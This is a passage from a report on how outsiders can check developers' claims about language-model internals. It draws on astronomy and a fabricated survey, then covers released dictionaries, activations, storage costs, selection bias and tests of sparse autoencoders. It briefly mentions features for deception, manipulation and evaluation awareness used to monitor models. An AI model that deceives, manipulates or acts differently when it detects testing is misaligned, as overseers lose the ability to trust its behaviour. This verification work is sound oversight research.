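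An offset this small matters most for distant stars. Suppose every parallax in the catalogue is 50 microarcseconds too small. A star with a true parallax of 1,000 microarcseconds is 1,000 parsecs away, but its listed parallax of 950 gives a distance about 5 percent too large. For a star with a true parallax of 200 microarcseconds, the listed value is 150 and the distance is 33 percent too large.

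Outside groups soon made their own estimates using objects whose distances they could measure in other ways. In *Confirmation of the Gaia DR2 parallax zero-point offset using asteroseismology and spectroscopy*, Zinn, Pinsonneault and colleagues (2018) used almost 3,500 red giant stars. A star's oscillations reveal its radius, which together with its temperature gives its true brightness. Comparing that with how bright the star looks gives its distance. The table shows their result beside the Gaia team's and some of the other estimates they collected.

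| Method | Amount by which Gaia's parallaxes were too small (microarcseconds) |
|---|---|
| Quasars (Gaia's team) | 29 |
| Oscillating red giants (Zinn and colleagues) | 53 ± 2 random, ± 9 systematic |
| 50 Cepheids, pulsating stars of known brightness | 46 ± 11 |
| RR Lyrae stars, another pulsating type | 57 ± 3 |
| 89 eclipsing pairs of stars | 82 ± 33 |
| Statistics of stellar motions | 54 ± 6 |
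| Radio astrometry | 75 ± 29 |

Each method has its own weaknesses, so their agreement on the direction of the error is strong evidence. Zinn and colleagues could also separate Gaia's errors from their own by comparing near stars with distant ones. A mistake in their temperatures or radii would change every parallax by the same percentage, whereas Gaia's offset changes every parallax by roughly the same amount.

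The outsiders' figures were mostly larger than the official one. The offset depends on brightness, and the quasars were faint while most of the outsiders' stars were bright, so the difference did not mean that either side had made a mistake.

Reanalysis of Gaia's own observations could not have settled the matter. Lindegren, Bastian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Gaia Early Data Release 3* that certain variations in the angle between the satellite's two telescopes affect the observations in the same way as a shift in every parallax. Gaia's data cannot separate the two effects, so astronomers have to compare the parallaxes with something external. Lindegren and colleagues, who are members of Gaia's astrometry team, supplied a correction with that release. It depends on a star's brightness, colour and position, and ranges from −94 to +36 microarcseconds. They called it tentative, noted that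 some of their tests reused the data behind it, and urged others to try other methods.

Others tested the correction. *The parallax zero point offset from Gaia EDR3 data* (2021) compares Gaia's new parallaxes with independent ones and finds a mean difference of about −39 microarcseconds, which is no longer measurable after the correction. The correction did less well in other tests. For bright stars, it relies on pairs of stars that orbit each other and so lie at the same distance. Gaia's team had used nearly 70,000 pairs, but only about 4,000 were at the bright end, and most of those were in the disc of the Milky Way. *Investigating Gaia EDR3 parallax systematics using asteroseismology of Cool Giant Stars* (2023) traces the correction's shortfall in other parts of the sky to this thin coverage. The outside astronomers who wrote it could identify the cause because Lindegren had privately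 sent them the list of pairs.

Ding, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Gaia DR3 Parallax Zero-point*, refitted the official formula with about 240,000 additional quasars, then tried a more flexible formula. Both left parallax errors in some patches of sky. Correcting each region from its nearest reference objects worked much better, but this only adjusts the published values. To recalibrate the instrument itself, they would have needed the measurements from Gaia's individual detectors, which they did not have.

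In June 2026, ahead of the fourth data release, Gaia's team released detector-level measurements of 12 objects, including Gaia BH3, a star orbiting a black hole. *ExoPlanetLab* (2026) describes outside software that reproduces the star's official orbit to within 0.7 standard errors on every quantity when run on measurements published in 2024. Using the June measurements instead moves the solution by roughly 1.2 to 1.8 standard errors. This change is modest, but someone who didn't check which version each result used could easily mistake it for a disagreement about method. The full release followed on 2 December 2026. According to CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026), it draws on 66 months of observations and is free for anyone to use.

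### Kepler's injected planets and simulated false alarms

Gaia's users could test its data on quasars, for which the right answer was already known, but the team behind NASA's Kepler telescope had to make its own test cases. Kepler monitored about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 for the slight, regular dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. Starspots, instrument faults and chance can produce similar dips, which are hard to tell apart from those caused by small planets on long orbits.

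Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues ran 32,534 periodic signals through a program called the Robovetter to build the final Kepler catalogue, which lists 4,034 planet candidates (*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog*, 2017). Users needed to know how many planets the program had rejected and how many of its candidates were noise.

For the first question, the team added artificial planet signals to the pixel data of 146,294 stars, ran the normal search on them, and counted how many of the signals it found the Robovetter then accepted. For the second, it needed realistic noise with no planets in it, and made this in two ways:

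- *Inversion* turns each star's brightness record upside down. A planet's dips become bumps, which the search ignores, while noise that swings both ways still produces dips.
- *Scrambling* puts the years of data in a different order. This breaks up a planet's regular timing but keeps the seasonal patterns of the instrument's noise.

The team used both inversion and scrambling because neither reproduced the false signals exactly. Inversion better reproduced a spike at about 372 days, Kepler's own orbital period, while scrambling better reproduced a broad excess at long periods. After removing stars with known planets or eclipsing companions, the team had 14,953 signals from the inverted data and 13,782 from the scrambled data. Any of these signals that the Robovetter accepted was a false alarm.

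For orbits under 100 days, the Robovetter kept more than 85 percent of the injected planets, and more than 98 percent of the catalogue's candidates were not noise. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars, the figures were 76.7 and 50.5 percent. So about half the candidates with the most Earth-like orbits are probably noise.

A program can reject nearly all noise and still produce a list like that. Suppose 5,000 false alarms enter the search and the program rejects 99 percent of them. Fifty get through, so if the program accepts 100 candidates in total, only half are real. An estimate of how common such planets are has to correct both for the false alarms that were accepted and for the real planets that were rejected. At the measured rates, 100 weak long-period candidates include about 50 genuine signals, out of about 66 that reached the Robovetter. Astronomers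 correct separately for the signals that the earlier search step missed.

These corrections can change scientific results. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the estimated frequency of small planets on Earth-like orbits changed by a factor of about 10, depending on whether a few candidates were real. They released the simulated signals, the Robovetter's code and its measurements of every signal, so that others could retune the program for their own purposes and measure the trade-offs. They also published and flagged 1,498 signals that existed only because of a software bug, but excluded them from their own analysis.

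The measured rates apply only to the software that produced them and to planets that resemble the injected ones. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) notes significant variation between software versions. The injections also left out some real effects, such as a planet crossing a pulsating star. Interpretability researchers who test their tools on models with planted behaviours face the same limits.

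### A challenge to LIGO's first detection

On 14 September 2015 the two LIGO detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, recorded a gravitational wave, a ripple in space from two merging black holes. It reached one detector about 7 milliseconds before the other. Because the detectors are thousands of kilometres apart, their noise should be unrelated, so a matching pattern in both is the main reason to believe a signal is real.

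Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017), a Copenhagen group outside the LIGO collaboration, reanalysed the released data in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*. They subtracted the best-fitting theoretical signal from each detector's record and compared what was left. The remainders were correlated, most strongly at the same time lag as the signal itself. The group found similar behaviour in two later events and concluded that LIGO had not yet clearly separated signal from noise. If the noise shared the signal's timing, part of the supposed signal could have been noise.

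A less alarming explanation was that an imperfect subtraction could have left some of the real signal in both records, with the real signal's lag. *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019), the reply from LIGO and its European partner Virgo, supports this. The leftovers from the discovery paper's figure did show a correlation of about 3 standard deviations at a lag of 7.45 milliseconds in the shortest time window. The collaborations called this marginally consistent with noise but took it as evidence that the subtraction in the figure was imperfect. When they subtracted a waveform fitted more carefully to the data, no significant correlation remained in any window.

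The critics had found a real defect in a prominent figure, but it did not undermine the detection. LIGO was defending its own result, so its reply alone might have left doubts, but two other analyses of the same data also found no significant correlation in the leftover noise. Outside groups have since searched LIGO's public data with their own software and reported mergers that the collaboration's searches had not listed.

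### BICEP2 and the missing dust maps

In early 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope that studied the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, announced that it had found a swirling pattern of polarisation called *B-modes*. Gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe would leave such a pattern, but dust in our own galaxy would too, because it gives off polarised light.

Astronomers can separate the two by observing at several frequencies, because dust gets brighter at higher frequencies in a characteristic way. BICEP2 observed at only one, 150 gigahertz. Its team had chosen a patch of sky where dust was faint and expected the dust's polarisation to be faint too. The European satellite Planck had observed the whole sky at nine frequencies, but its team had not released the polarisation maps for that patch. Planck's first papers on polarised dust left out 21 percent of the sky, including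 BICEP2's patch.

One of the BICEP2 team's own dust models seems to have come from a digitised presentation slide, which other researchers then digitised themselves, according to *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014). *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (2014) describes the most careful attempt to use Planck's preliminary maps. The researchers measured the polarisation pattern at 353 gigahertz, where dust dominates, allowed for the instrument's noise, and scaled the result down to 150 gigahertz. They used this estimate only as a final cross-check, though they wrote that the preliminary maps were still the best public maps of polarised dust.

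This work cast doubt on the announcement but couldn't settle how much of the signal was dust, because any error in reading colours off a slide, or in guessing how the map behind it had been processed, would make the estimate wrong too. In September the Planck team published its own analysis, *Planck intermediate results. XXX. The angular power spectrum of polarized dust emission* (2014), which covered the patch. The team identified other regions where the dust signal might be about half as strong, and said that a proper assessment required a joint analysis of the two datasets with the same masks, filters and colour corrections.

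The two teams did this together and, according to *An Introduction to the Planck Mission* (2017), reported in 2015 that BICEP2's signal came from dust. BICEP2 had measured the polarisation well enough, but releasing more of its own data would not have fixed the interpretation, because another team held the evidence that could test it. Similarly, transcripts in which a "deception" feature was active cannot show how often the feature is active in ordinary text.

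### A fabricated survey

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by the political scientists Michael LaCour and Donald Green. It reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people for over a year. LaCour posted a dataset of 11,948 voters, who had supposedly rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 100 in repeated surveys.

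David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and wanted to extend it. Their pilot, in May 2015, got a much lower response rate than LaCour had reported, so they contacted the survey firm they believed he had used. The firm had never heard of the project. Broockman and Kalla then reexamined the data with a colleague, Peter Aronow. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports their findings.

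They first recomputed one of the study's main results to confirm they had the right file, and got exactly the published figure of 6.8. If they had stopped there, they would have found nothing wrong with the study.

The irregularities were in the individual answers. People usually give somewhat different ratings when asked the same question twice, but in the second of the paper's two experiments, the control group's first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.97. In the first survey, 19 percent of that group chose exactly 50, as people tend to do on such scales. Only 3 percent did in the second survey, and the new ratings from those who had chosen 50 before formed a smooth bell curve around it.

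The first survey did look like real data, so Broockman suspected that it came from somewhere else. LaCour's paper mentioned a national survey from 2012, the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project. That survey was not generally public, but Kalla found a copy in the replication files of an unrelated article. The team compared the two sets of ratings with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The result was 0.0087, a difference that chance could easily produce. The figure ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 for other samples that were asked the same question. The 0.06 was for the national survey's Californian respondents, who should have matched better than the whole country if LaCour had surveyed Los Angeles.

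Broockman and colleagues then took the national ratings, added random noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and cut off anything below 0 or above 100. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from LaCour's third survey. They wrote that no single irregularity was conclusive, but a simple procedure that reproduces all of them is very hard to explain away.

Broockman and colleagues sent Green their report and code on 17 May, two days after the call to the survey firm. On 19 May, after hearing that LaCour had admitted misdescribing parts of the data collection, Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. The same day, Broockman and colleagues published the report with their code and a copy of the dataset. By then the original dataset no longer appeared to be available from the archive where LaCour had posted it.

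## Choosing which artifacts a given claim needs

Broockman and his colleagues caught the fabricated survey because they had every respondent's individual answers. The averages printed in *Science* alone would have given them almost nothing to examine. Checking claims about model internals also requires the right files, which differ from claim to claim. A developer can release terabytes of material and still leave out the one item needed to check a particular claim.

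The table shows what outsiders can settle with each of five kinds of release. If a claim is about a dictionary feature, the last three rows assume that outsiders also have the dictionary.

| Release | A feature exists | Its label is right | It causes a behaviour | Something is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and example texts only | Plausible, but not testable | Readers can spot a label that doesn't fit the printed texts | Nothing | Nothing |
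| Dictionary only | Only that the file contains the direction | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recorded activations | Yes, for the recorded texts | Partly: counterexamples may turn up among the recorded texts | Only timing and correlation, which can rule out a cause that comes too late | Only for the recorded texts, and only if the method would have found it |
| Weights | Yes, on any text | Yes, as far as the search for counterexamples goes | Yes, by steering | Outsiders can search any text, but still need to know how often the search misses |
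| Weights, training data and code | Yes, and also how it arose | As above, with the texts the model learned from | Yes, and also by retraining without suspect data | Stronger evidence, because outsiders can also look for a source of the behaviour |

The first row applies to outsiders studying Claude. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for tracing how a model arrives at an output, but it works on other developers' open-weight models.

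### Dictionaries and activations on their own

A dictionary is a tool for rewriting activations, so someone who has no activations has nothing to put into it, even though it can contain hundreds of thousands of features. In the three-number example, someone who had the two features' directions and the probe for "this is a test" could work out that each unit of the second feature adds 1.0 to the probe's total and each unit of the first subtracts 0.2. But they could not find out whether either feature had ever been active on any text. They also couldn't list the output words a feature promotes, because that calculation uses the part of the weights that turns the model's last activation into scores for words.

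Recorded activations are much more useful because they allow reanalysis. An outsider can train a new probe on them, fit a second dictionary, or apply a different method. *ICA Lens* (2026) took one million activations per layer from each of three small models and applied independent component analysis, an older statistical technique for finding directions whose values vary independently of one another. For a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, a sample of that size would be only about 11 gigabytes per layer, so a developer could easily release one for outsiders to analyze in this way.

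Recorded activations don't allow interventions. Anyone can subtract a feature from a recorded activation, but the effect on the model's reply depends on all the later layers, which only someone with the weights can compute. The developer could steer the model and release the activations from that run, but outsiders would be limited to the directions and strengths the developer had picked. The Mythos Preview experiment with "unsafe and risky code" shows how misleading a single setting can be.

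Nor can outsiders try new inputs, such as chess commentary for the "strategic manipulation" feature, unless the recorded texts happen to include some.

Weights remove both limits. With training data and code, researchers can also investigate where a feature or behaviour came from. Someone who found a feature that represents being tested could look for documents about AI testing in the training data, retrain a small model without them, and see whether the feature still formed. The data also help test claims that a behaviour is absent, since a search might turn up material that could have taught it to the model. Finding none would support such a claim but not prove it, because a model can combine what it learned from separate harmless documents.

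### What developers have released

Most public dictionaries are for open-weight models, so anyone who downloads a dictionary can also get the model's weights. The collections differ mainly in how many layers they cover and in whether outsiders can get the text used to train the dictionaries.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released the first very large collection, more than 2,000 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Earlier work on modern models had usually covered a single layer, often of a model that outsiders couldn't download. The project used over a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3 and saved roughly 22 petabytes of activations, which explains why few groups outside industry had tried anything on this scale.

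Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, appeared in December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat-tuned versions. The chat versions matter for safety claims because they are closer to what people use. The release also includes *transcoders*, which approximate the calculation inside part of a layer instead of its result, and so help users follow one feature's influence on later ones. According to Google DeepMind (2025), making the release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The team trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training text, which Google has not published, so outsiders can use the base-model dictionaries but can't retrain them on the same material.

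The interpretability company Goodfire covers far less of each model but includes a larger one. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, offers a dictionary for one layer of each model. That is enough to check a claim about a feature at that layer, but anyone who wants to know how the feature develops earlier in the model has to train more dictionaries. A model with 70 billion weights is also too big for most people's hardware, but Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, lets people send their own prompts to the 70B model and see how strongly its features activate.

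In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), with dictionaries for every layer of seven models. The team used in-house training data, as Google did, and mostly worked on base models. It also left out extremely large activations, which in two of the models were most common at the first token of a text. This is a sensible way to stabilise training, but it makes the dictionaries a poor guide to what happens at that token. Users can browse Qwen-Scope's features on Neuronpedia, but the site's *Qwen Scope* page doesn't currently let them run new text. To look for counterexamples, they have to download the model and dictionary and run both themselves.

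The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, come closest to the table's last row. The University of Washington's *olmo-mix-1124 Dataset* page describes the OLMo 2 training data, public under an open licence since November 2024. Volunteers have built on this openness with *olmo 3 7b think saes*, which provides a dictionary for an Olmo 3 reasoning model, with the code and a list of the public text files used to make it.

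Another volunteer release, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, applies the Jacobian lens to snapshots of the model from different stages of training. The lens estimates how small changes to an activation alter the model's later computation. Its author used the settings recorded with a published lens for a Qwen model, after checking the new code by reproducing that lens. The reproduction matched the published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.9984, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Outsiders can't do a similar analysis of the sharp rise in evaluation awareness that Anthropic found during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

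| Collection | Models | Parts of the model covered | Text used to train the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Three points in every layer of 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Not public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Three points in every layer | Not public for base versions; public prompts with Gemma's replies for chat versions |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 19 of 8B, layer 50 of 70B | Builds on earlier work with a public chat dataset |
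| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | The output of every layer | Not public |
| olmo 3 7b think saes | Olmo 3 7B Think | Layer outputs | Public |

Neuronpedia brings many of these together. It now lists about 40 models, including Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, up from 11 when its founder made the site's code public (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). People can steer some of the models and search more than 50 million features. For bulk analysis, researchers can download complete exports for some dictionaries and, according to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* page, request others by email.

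Public datasets of raw activations are scarcer. Open Concept Steering, a community project, has posted activations from OLMo 2. Another volunteer, agu18dec, publishes *oracle-lens-data*, which contains texts and a script that regenerates the activations from them. This takes far less space than storing the activations themselves.

### Why storage forces a choice

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and computes 5,376 numbers per token at each, as Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, shows. If each number takes 2 bytes, recording a billion tokens requires:

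5,376 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000,000 = 10.75 terabytes for one layer

10.75 terabytes × 62 = 667 terabytes for all of them

A billion tokens is a small fraction of what dictionary builders use. Most of the original Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 to 16 billion. Storing the 667 terabytes in the cloud at about $0.79 per terabyte per day would cost more than $190,000 a year, before download charges. Storing one layer would cost about $3,100 a year.

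The weights take up only about 54 gigabytes at the same precision, as much as one layer's activations for 5 million tokens. The billion tokens of text would fit in about 4 gigabytes. A developer willing to release weights can therefore leave out the activations and let outsiders regenerate the ones they need. The outsiders then bear the cost, which can be considerable. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them.

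Developers of closed models can't take this shortcut, and their models are often much bigger than Gemma. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Even researchers with open models usually keep only some of the activations they could save. For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), researchers saved activations from selected layers during text generation, and these still took up about 3 terabytes.

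A smaller sample of activations could sometimes be enough to train a second dictionary. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that they could store 8 to 64 times fewer activations and reuse them during training with negligible loss of dictionary quality. Such a sample would be much less useful for checking that something is absent, because a rare behaviour might occur only in the texts that the developer left out.

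### How selection can bias a check

Suppose a developer screens 10,000 transcripts for manipulation, which occurs in 100 of them. The developer's feature flags 150 transcripts, of which 60 contain manipulation. If the developer releases activations for only the 150 flagged transcripts, outsiders can find the 90 false alarms but not the 40 cases that the feature missed. This is true even if the developer had an innocent reason for the limited release, such as having saved only the transcripts its staff reviewed.

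A random sample of the 9,850 unflagged transcripts would help a lot. In a sample of 1,000, outsiders would expect to find about 4 of the missed cases, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that the feature misses a substantial share.

The choice of features matters as much as the choice of texts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a tool that writes texts meant to activate a given feature. A feature counted as a failure if none of eight attempts activated it. The tool failed on 11.6 percent of features in a uniform random sample and 34.1 percent in a sample weighted towards rarely active features. The researchers published both figures, but a developer who reported only the first would give readers too favorable a view of the tool if the dangerous features were rare ones.

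Open releases involve selection too. For one set of GPT-2 dictionaries on Neuronpedia, the example passages come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that is active on average once in ten million tokens would have about a 73 percent chance of never appearing in them. Because GPT-2's weights are public, anyone who suspects that examples are missing can run more text through the model, whereas with a closed model they would have to ask the developer.

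The simplest protection is for the developer to fix a sampling rule before it looks at the results, publish the rule, and include a random sample. It is better still to let outsiders choose the sample. The developer first publishes a *hash* of every transcript, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the outsiders then name the transcripts they want. The developer could not edit a file undetected after learning that someone had requested it, though it could still have left embarrassing transcripts off the original list.

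### A deposit checklist

Many checks fail for duller reasons than biased selection, such as a missing setting or a mislabelled file. A deposit that supports an internals claim should include:

- Hashes of all the files, so that two people who get different results can confirm that they started from the same material.
- The exact model version, down to the training snapshot. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model describes one folder as containing dictionaries for the 270-million-parameter base model. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the example features come from the 27B model in one paragraph and the 270M model in another. Some are from layer 53, which the small model doesn't have, so readers can work out the answer in this case.
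- The layer, the point within it, and how the developer counts. McDougall and colleagues number layers from 0, while the Qwen team's overview numbers them from 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a further trap in a popular software library. The first entry in its list of layer outputs is the model's input, and the last is on a different scale from the rest.
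- The token positions. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used the last token of each sentence, whereas the probe study averaged the last eight tokens of the prompt. Goodfire's software also has to track which text each activation came from, because the server mixes unrelated texts together and splits long ones to save time. A mistake at this step could spoil everything after it, as the reversed signs did for MsbA.
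- The prompt template and any averaging or subtraction. The creator of *thinkies v3*, a dataset of activations for short phrases, averaged each phrase over 16 templates, subtracted an overall reference average, and included that average so that users can add it back. Without the subtraction, any two phrases look almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.996.
- The numerical precision. Storing numbers in 2 bytes instead of 4 halves the cost, but rounding can switch a feature on or off if its strength is close to the threshold.
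- The random seeds, which are the starting values for every random choice in training and sampling.
- The code, with the version of every library. Some dictionaries require users to subtract a stored list of numbers from each activation first, while Google's team built that step into the Gemma Scope files. For *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), researchers had to follow the conventions of the library that trained each dictionary. Written descriptions are no substitute. Henry's earlier drafts described a threshold for finding the end of a region of layers, but the software had never used it.
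- The full set of prompts, including the calibration texts behind any threshold.
- The failed attempts. If a developer tries 20 useless directions and each has a 5 percent chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. Anthropic reported all four directions it tried on Opus 4.6, so readers know that three of them did little.

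## Re-running a published result and testing its dictionary

Once a developer has released everything on that checklist, an outsider can start testing. It makes sense to begin with the tests that take the least effort, because an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary. The order below suits most claims that depend on a dictionary feature.

| Test | Measure | How a failure looks |
|---|---|---|
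| Rerun the analysis | Gap between published and recomputed numbers | The same files give different results |
| Check the reconstruction | Fraction of variance explained; rise in the model's prediction loss | A high first score alongside a large rise in loss |
| Randomise something | The same scores for a random dictionary or untrained model | The random version scores almost as well |
| Retrain the dictionary | Share of features with a close match | The feature in the claim has no match |
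| Try new text | Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Silence on clear cases, or activity on near misses |
| Intervene | Change in the model's output | No more effect than a random direction has |
| Train a plain probe | Accuracy on unseen text | The probe does as well without the dictionary |

### Reproducing the reported numbers

A rerun with the same files, settings and random seeds should match the published numbers apart from rounding, and any larger gap needs an explanation.

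Many of the numbers published about dictionaries are *label scores*. These measure how accurately a language model predicts where a feature is active in some passages, given the feature's label.

Neuronpedia stores the scoring model's individual answers for some features. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used these answers to recompute the scores of 1,001 runs, and 112 of them differed from the score on the website. The averages were close (0.838 recomputed, 0.845 displayed), so comparing only the averages would have hidden most of the problem. Chen couldn't repeat the tests exactly because the stored files don't record which tokens the scoring program had marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks using the program's current code.

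Label scores also vary by chance. In an experiment on two models, with about 250 features from each, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time and measured how well each feature kept its score:

reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature across repeats)

A reliability of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the differences between features are noise. When only the random draw of example passages changed, reliability was between −0.08 and 0.35 for all four types of score (estimates can fall slightly below zero). For three of the four, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. The average over all features stayed fairly steady in most conditions. An outsider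 could therefore reproduce a dictionary's average label score but get a very different score for the feature a safety claim depends on.

These choices also had a much larger effect than the type of dictionary. For one score on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of dictionary for less than 7 percent.

### Reconstruction error and prediction loss

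The next test is how much of the activations the dictionary captures:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared length of the error) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

This treats every part of an activation as equally important, but the model may depend heavily on a small part. So the outsider also runs the model with each activation replaced by its reconstruction and measures how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The usual measure is *cross-entropy loss*, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Researchers often report the result as a share:

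loss recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with reconstructions) ÷ (rise in loss with all activations set to zero)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 when a dictionary's reconstructions replace a layer's activations, and 8.0 when zeros replace them. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/6.0, or 95 percent, even though a rise of 0.3 means that the model's typical probability for the right token has fallen by about 26 percent. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any dictionary looks good by comparison, so a deposit should include the rise in loss as well as the percentage recovered.

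The fraction of variance explained can overstate a dictionary's quality even more. In many language models, a few activation values are enormous, and a single direction can account for most of the variance in the middle layers. If that direction accounts for 99 percent, a dictionary that reproduces it perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance scores 99.5 percent.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in ten models. Where a dictionary reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the rest is approximately:

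unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share ÷ (1 − the direction's share of the variance)

Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Excluding that direction made the unexplained share about 890 times as large. Released dictionaries can have a milder form of the problem. In Gemma Scope 2, excluding the dominant direction made the unexplained share about 2.1 times as large.

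Anyone with the activations can find the dominant direction, remove it and recalculate the score. Leaving out the first token, where huge activation values often occur, is easier but unreliable. It cut the direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share in Qwen 2.5 7B was still 99.7 percent.

### Random dictionaries and untrained models

Even an accurate reconstruction score doesn't show that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) on artificial activations built from a set of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of dictionary they trained explained 71 percent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best found 43 percent. The directions the dictionaries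 found were almost all common ones, so such a dictionary would be likely to miss a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with restricted ones, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version and fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

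The soft-frozen dictionaries did nearly as well as the ordinary ones, scoring 0.79 against 0.85 for variance explained and 0.87 against 0.90 for labels. They also matched the ordinary dictionaries in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

These results are weaker evidence against dictionaries than they seem, because a soft-frozen dictionary isn't really random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions did much worse at reconstruction, scoring 0.58 and 0.60, and when the random part determined when features were active, only about 30 percent of features had a label score above 0.7. But a dictionary with completely random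 directions matched an ordinary one, at 0.70, when each had to detect a concept such as a text's sentiment with its single best feature. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not dictionaries themselves.

The other baseline randomises the model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For comparison, they trained dictionaries on copies with random weights and on the models before any training. They also ran a trained model on noise, with a new random input each time a word appeared. A Llama model wrote and tested labels for 100 features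 from each dictionary.

For the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer in smaller models. An untrained model hasn't learned anything about deception or any other topic, so its high label scores must come from something simpler. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words. This probably explains the random models' high scores, because a label like "the word *however*" is accurate and easy to test even though it shows nothing about what the model has learned.

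The experiment covers a single family of models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models. But it gives outsiders a control that is easy to run. If the feature in a claim has a close counterpart in a randomised copy of the model, the feature probably reflects the text more than the model's training.

### Another seed, another size

Retraining a dictionary with a different seed can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of dictionaries trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the seed changed. An algorithm matched the features across each pair of dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted two matched features as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, both for the directions that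 rebuild the activation and for those that detect the feature.

By this measure, dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. An older type of dictionary was more stable than the newer ones.

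An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.865. Its closest match in the second dictionary responded to word fragments. Both dictionaries came from the same model, so someone who trained only the second would not have found the citation feature. A developer who reports finding no feature for some danger should therefore say how many dictionaries it trained. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it appears.

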